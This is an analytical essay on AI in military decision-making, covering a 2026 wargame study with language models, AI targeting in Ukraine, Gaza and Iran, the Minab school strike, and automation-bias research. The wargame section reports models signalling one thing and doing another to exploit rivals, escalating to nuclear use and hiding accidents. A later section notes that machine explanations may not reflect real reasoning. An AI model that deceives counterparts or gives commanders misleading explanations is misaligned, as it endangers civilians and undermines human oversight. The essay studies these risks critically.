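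Payne (2026) used a simulation to study how language models reason about an enemy. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

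On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from 30 written options, which Payne scored from −95 (complete surrender) to 1000 (strategic nuclear war) without showing them the scores. To simulate the fog of war, he added accidents. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 percent chance of moving one to three steps up the scale, and only the side that suffered the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

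In *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, much of it about each other's beliefs and reputations. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but often went further once the fighting grew serious. Payne quotes it explaining that a rival expected restraint and that escalating "exploits that miscalculation".

| Model | Average forecast error (points) | Forecasts within 50 points | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
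|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

*Wins exclude the games in which a model played itself.*

Payne considers these forecasts generally accurate, but the scale makes that hard to judge. Everything from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war lies between 3 and 100, so an 85-point error could mean confusing a protest with a ground invasion. Near the top of the scale, 85 points is less than the gap between a strategic nuclear threat and a final warning. No people played, so the figures cannot show whether officers would have done better.

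The models' forecasts failed worst in games with deadlines. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in open-ended games that it lost every one against another model, and its opponents came to discount its threats. But it escalated sharply as a deadline approached. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. It interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve and predicted at most a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won.

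The Regime Survival game, which had a limit of 20 turns, shows how a wrong forecast and an accident can combine. GPT-5.2 was losing territory to Gemini. On turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat (350) but launched only a conventional offensive (80). On turn 19 Gemini forecast another conventional move, an all-out mobilisation (100), reasoning that GPT-5.2 feared its nuclear superiority. GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign (725), which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then pushed this up three steps to 1000, an attack on the capital and population centres. (Some of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose 1000, but the main text gives 725.)

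Gemini's forecast was 625 points below what GPT-5.2 chose and 900 below the actual outcome. Even a perfect forecast of GPT-5.2's choice would have been 275 points too low, because friction pushed the outcome that far beyond what GPT-5.2 chose.

No model made a concession in any of the 21 games, although eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Their mildest action was to return their forces to their starting positions, in about 7 percent of choices. Payne finds this alarming, but his rules explain some of it. The side that escalated further usually gained territory, and territory decided the winner. The instructions for several scenarios also warned that backing down would bring disaster. A human player given the same rules and instructions might also concede very little.

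Accidental escalations occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that one was unintended, although the instructions prompted the models to consider doing so. Their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. This was poor abduction, because they blamed the other side's character when an accident was also a possible explanation. GPT-5.2 made a similar mistake when it attributed Claude's broken promises to "poor self-calibration", though they were part of a plan. In another game, Gemini correctly suggested that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might conceal preparations for a real strike, but it forecast only a threat just before GPT-5.2 attacked. If Hunter and Bowen are right, a machine could not have thought of that explanation. Gemini did, but gave it too little weight, as human intelligence services have often done before a surprise attack.

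Twenty-one games are too few to support firm conclusions about any one model, and the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. All three companies have since released newer models, as Payne expected, and these may forecast better or concede more readily. GPT-5.2's behavior is a poor guide to whether they will, since it changed completely in games with a deadline.

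Payne's view of what machines can do has changed a lot. In 2021 he thought they struggled with the question "What are you thinking?" In 2026 he calls strategy a "dance of minds" and writes that all three models "understand that strategy is psychology". His view on emotion has changed less. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also suggests that the human nuclear taboo may be weaker than it looks, because history contains only crises that ended without nuclear use. If the first explanation is right, a machine can reason well about strategy and still be dangerous to consult, because it does not dread what a human leader would.

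### Strategies that commanders cannot follow

If a machine became a better strategist than any general, commanders might struggle to judge its plans. In 1863 Ulysses S. Grant decided to cut his army loose from its supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear. William Tecumseh Sherman, an excellent general, thought the plan reckless but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) expect advanced AI to put commanders in Sherman's position. They argue that the more original a machine's plan is, the harder it will be for people to understand, and that a commander who rejects such plans may lose to an enemy who accepts them.

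Asking the machine to explain itself may not help. Hill and Blair compare its explanations to what parents tell children about Santa Claus, a satisfying story unconnected with how the presents arrived. Payne's experiment gives this worry some support. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often recognised that opponents were exploiting its restraint but carried on as before, so a commander who read its reasoning would have expected it to act differently. Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, suggests that people might be unable to follow a superintelligent machine's thinking at all. Compagnoni adds that even that machine would lack perfect knowledge, because war is nonlinear. Its commander would have to trust a plan that he could not follow and that might be wrong.

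Hill and Blair's remedy comes from the artillery, where crews calculate firing data separately and fire only if the results match. Several independently built AI systems would work on the same problem, and a plan they agreed on would go to the commander. If they disagreed, people would investigate. How much this helps depends on how independent the systems are. If three systems each err 10 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong in one case in a thousand. If they learned from the same histories and wargames, all three could be wrong in nearly 10 percent of cases.

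The remedy also works worst for the brilliant plans that Hill and Blair most want to keep. If Sherman had been the second system, he would have disagreed with Grant, and officers who mostly thought as Sherman did would then have reviewed the plan. Sherman accepted the plan because he knew and trusted Grant. A machine could earn similar trust in supply planning or small engagements, where results come quickly and often, but wars are too rare for it to build much of a record as a strategist.

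## Has AI given commanders a clearer picture in practice?

AI has almost no track record in strategy, but armed forces have used it to find targets in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, and it has made that work much faster. There is far less evidence on how often the targets were what commanders believed them to be.

### More targets, found faster

In Ukraine, the best-documented gain from AI comes at the end of a drone attack. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot just before impact, and software that has locked on to the target can steer the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. *The Fog of AI War* (Csernatoni, 2026) also credits AI retrained on classified battlefield data with higher engagement rates, but gives no figure. These gains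 mostly reduce friction rather than fog, because a person has usually found the target and decided to hit it before the jamming starts.

Recognising objects in the first place is harder. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Military Times, put Maven's accuracy at roughly 60 percent, against 84 percent for human analysts, and below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer software may well do better. Even the old figures leave room for a clearer picture, because analysts cannot watch everything. If they have time for only 5 percent of the drone footage, they will find about 4 percent of the vehicles in it, while a machine that processes all of it finds 60 percent. (This treats accuracy as the share of vehicles found and ignores false alarms, which somebody has to check.)

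The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was a much larger test. Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Anthropic's language model Claude ran inside it, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI tools did in seconds work that had taken hours or days.

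Missile defence may be the clearest success. Csernatoni describes Israeli command systems that combine American and Israeli radars and launchers and decide which launcher should intercept each incoming missile, so that two batteries don't waste interceptors on the same one. This is close to the best case in Goldfarb and Lindsay's scheme, because everyone agrees on the goal, a ballistic missile follows a fairly predictable path, and the crew learns within minutes whether the interception worked.

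The target counts from Iran show how much the Americans struck, but not how many of the 13,000 places were what the target list said they were, and nobody has published an error rate. The White House called all 13,000 legitimate military targets, while journalists documented destroyed civilian buildings.

In Gaza, the concern is how little time people had to check the software's recommendations. Csernatoni cites reports that Gospel, an Israeli system that recommends buildings and other infrastructure to strike, produced 200 recommendations in under two weeks, whereas human officers might have produced 50 in a year. Another system, Lavender, used surveillance data to score tens of thousands of Palestinian men. Analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation, mostly to confirm that the target was male. The Lavender figures come from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke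 anonymously to journalists, and the Israeli military describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers are right, Lavender produced many more names without making anyone much surer about each one.

### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths, has named 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Munitions experts identified the debris as parts of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that neither Iran nor Israel has. The school building once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base next door, but satellite images show that a wall had separated the two for about ten years.

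The main cause seems to have been outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. A preliminary American inquiry found that officers at Central Command had used it to set the target's coordinates, according to people briefed on the inquiry. As of October, Airwars had recorded no official admission of responsibility. Cooper told Congress in May that the incident "correlated" with an American strike, and said the school was part of an active base.

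AI's role is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that human error was more likely. The base was probably on a list that analysts had built up over decades, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), whose sources thought AI might even have prevented the disaster by comparing old satellite images with new ones or simply by searching the internet, since the school had a website.

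In September, officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review gave Bloomberg a different account. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises their findings as flawed intelligence, old imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, though its headline mentions only AI. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (CCTV, 2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting, adds that American analysts had noticed the changes at the site by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database. It also reports that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag information that was out of date or inconsistent. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

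Senior officers may also have known about the problem. Common Dreams reports that three sources told CNN that commanders had received warnings that the target list relied on old intelligence, but bypassed those warnings for the sake of "expediency". The full findings could settle some of this. However, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would hold them back until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

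So there is good evidence that old data led to the strike, and no public evidence that Maven chose the school or that a language model misread an image. If the September account is right, the software contributed because staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound, although nobody had required the software to give one. Psychologists call this an omission error, a form of automation bias. Requiring human approval does little to prevent it, because the person approving the strike sees nothing to object to.

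Decisions made long before a battle can contribute to such mistakes. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines several earlier accidents, including those in which American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003, and traces part of the risk to how procurement officials and contractors decided to develop the software. In the Minab case, somebody had to decide whether Maven, the intelligence agency or Central Command would check how old the data was.

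Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplified existing failures and did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one entry in 500 on a target list is a school or clinic that nobody has relabelled. A force that strikes 20 targets a day will hit a school or clinic about every 25 days, which leaves time to discover the first mistake and recheck the list. At 340 targets a day, it will hit about two every three days. The list has the same share of errors in both cases, but at the higher rate the force strikes targets much faster than anyone can correct the list.

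### Was the failure in Iran one of information or of strategy?

John Arquilla, a professor emeritus at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argued in the magazine *Noema* in August 2026 that AI-aided air power failed against Iran. A shortage of targets is unlikely to be the reason, since the Americans struck more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets in 38 days. But as Brenner writes in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), President Trump had been certain, wrongly, that the Iranian government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz.

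This was mainly a failure of strategy, though some important information was missing too. As in Vietnam, counting targets could not show how much the enemy's leaders would choose to endure. Before the war, Washington needed to forecast that and decide whether the war was worth fighting if the forecast proved wrong, but Maven addressed neither problem.

The outcome is only weak evidence against the software, because air campaigns rarely bring down governments on their own. It is better evidence against the hope that speed can make up for not understanding the opponent. The pace of the campaign had reduced Iran's ability to strike back, two people familiar with Maven's use told the Washington Post, but Iran's leaders still had time to choose their most damaging reply.

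Even an accurate picture of a target leaves a political decision to make. Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser says whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser says whether it would be wise. A lawful strike on the right person can still split a coalition or anger a country whose help is needed for a peace settlement. With hundreds of strikes a day, a policy adviser probably could not consider more than a few properly.

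### Experiments with people

Wars are poor tests of whether AI gives commanders a clearer picture, because no one can fight the same campaign again without the software. Exercises and surveys allow better comparisons, but so far they have measured fairly narrow things.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two American exercises from July 2025. In one, a wargame at the US Army War College, one team could consult Donovan, a system running the language model GPT-4o on a classified network. The team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players didn't notice for 30 minutes of play. Even then, one of them defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

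In the other exercise, student strategists had to respond to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither they nor Donovan raised the question of Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as proof that such systems are incapable of abduction, but the students missed Taiwan too, so the exercise does not show a difference between people and machines. It also gives some evidence that people do not simply defer to the system, because the students' final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first one. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They report no scores or repeated trials, and the model is now old.

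The US Air Force has published more numbers from its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) trials. Battle managers produced courses of action for simulated problems, some with software and some without. The Air Force reported that in the second trial, software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as the teams working alone. In a later trial, the Air Force rated 97 percent of the best software's plans as viable and tactically valid, against 48 percent of the human plans, which took about 19 minutes.

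That difference is large, even if it compares the best software with typical people. After an early trial, Major General Robert Claude said the machine's plans came faster but were not all viable, so the tools seem to have improved quickly. But a viable plan is one that could work with the forces available. These figures do not measure how well it would work against an enemy who had seen similar plans and prepared for them. Having thirty times as many options also does not help a commander who has no time to compare them.

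Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a 2024 study. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then gave them advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

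The participants were members of the public whose mistakes put no lives at risk, so the result may not carry over to officers. If it does, a short course on AI could make officers more likely to accept its errors than no course at all. Armies teaching thousands of people to use Maven could test this with little effort by giving trainees some wrong recommendations before and after the training.

### The critics' predictions and the evidence

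Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, thinks AI will not end strategic surprise. He accepts that AI recalls and summarises information superbly, has transformed battlefield targeting, can help planners place scarce defences, and may add hours or days of warning. But he argues that the data that matter most are often missing, and that past behaviour is a poor guide to a bold enemy. In 1962 the United States sent no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviets had not put offensive missiles there, because the Soviets had never done anything like it. Brenner expects a system trained on historical data to make the same kind of error.

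John McCone, the CIA's director, guessed correctly that the air-defence missiles arriving in Cuba were there to protect something valuable. It is an open question whether a current language model would reach the same conclusion as McCone or as his analysts. Testing one on the Cuban case would not settle it, because the models' training data include the outcome. There is no public record of how well AI has warned of surprise attacks, so Brenner's prediction rests on history and theory.

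Some of Brenner's history also suggests a use for AI. In 1941, senior American officers refused to run a wargame about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable. Software makes improbable scenarios easy to run, so a junior officer can now explore one without an admiral's permission. The admiral may still ignore the result, which is Brenner's point about closed minds. He adds that when an attack looks too risky to attempt, the target doesn't prepare for it, which makes the attack less risky. An enemy who learned which attacks the other side's software rated unlikely would know which ones to consider first.

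Csernatoni argues that AI replaces the old fog, which came from too little knowledge, with a new one, in which scores and recommendations arrive faster than anyone can evaluate them. The problem is older than this suggests, since Clausewitz complained of a flood of false and contradictory reports. The reports from Gaza fit the argument well. The evidence from Iran is thinner, but one person familiar with American targeting told the Washington Post that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts who kept the database current.

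*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) raises concerns about how long use of AI will affect commanders. It expects officers to defer to the machine, the concern with the most evidence, including the Horowitz and Kahn study and the reports about Minab. The paper cites research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong.

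They also fear that armies will come to rely on a few similar models, leaving nobody to notice what those models miss. Theo Lipsky, a US Army captain, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that the army wants junior leaders to use their own initiative, but that if they all consult the same model, it has in effect centralised command in the software. He would give units faulty AI in exercises and grade leaders on whether they notice when it contradicts what they can see. Neither article offers a case of this happening in war. The danger is plausible, since shared errors would also defeat Hill and Blair's cross-checks and remove the kind of disagreement that made McCone useful in 1962.

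Their remaining worry is that commanders will lose their coup d'oeil from lack of practice. No study seems to have tested this on commanders, and the nearest evidence comes from medicine. In a Polish study published in 2025, experienced doctors used AI to help them find growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without AI, the share of patients in whom they found precancerous growths fell from 28 percent before they began using it to 22 percent a few months afterwards. Other changes might explain some of the drop. But these doctors performed the task every week, while a general may go a whole career without commanding in a major war, and so has less skill to lose and fewer chances to notice losing it.

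In *Untying the OODA Loop*, White (2026) considers future systems that act automatically once their confidence in a forecast passes a set level. Two such systems on opposite sides could each treat the other's reaction as a new threat and start a crisis that nobody ordered. White wants commanders to set the confidence levels in advance and install automatic circuit-breakers. No case of this is known in war. Payne's simulated crises come close, but his models had time to reason before each move. A closer parallel is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9 percent before they largely recovered, all within about half an hour. An exchange can halt trading on both sides at once, but two enemies have no equivalent authority above them, so a side that installs a circuit-breaker alone has to trust the other not to exploit the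 pause.

### Compared with what?

Human staffs make terrible mistakes without AI. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two other American strikes, one on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Lipsky concedes that officers can take fright at a nonexistent enemy without a machine. A fair assessment therefore compares command with AI to command without it, and by that standard a system can make many errors and still be an improvement.

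Research outside the military partly supports this reply. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better on average than people alone. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, especially when making decisions. People often overruled the AI when it was right and followed it when it was wrong.

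The comparison also depends on whether one counts the error rate or the number of errors. Suppose a staff without AI strikes 100 targets a day and makes mistakes on 2 percent of them, while a staff with AI strikes 340 and makes mistakes on 1 percent. The second staff has a clearer picture of each target, but it makes 3.4 mistakes a day instead of 2. Whether that is better depends on what the extra strikes achieve, and in Iran they did not bring about the collapse that Trump expected.

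A direct test would be fairly simple. The Pentagon could take its target list for Iran as it stood on 27 February and have software compare every entry with recent satellite images and public records. Human analysts could do the same job in a fixed number of hours. Investigators could then count the out-of-date entries each had caught and check whether the school at Minab was among them.
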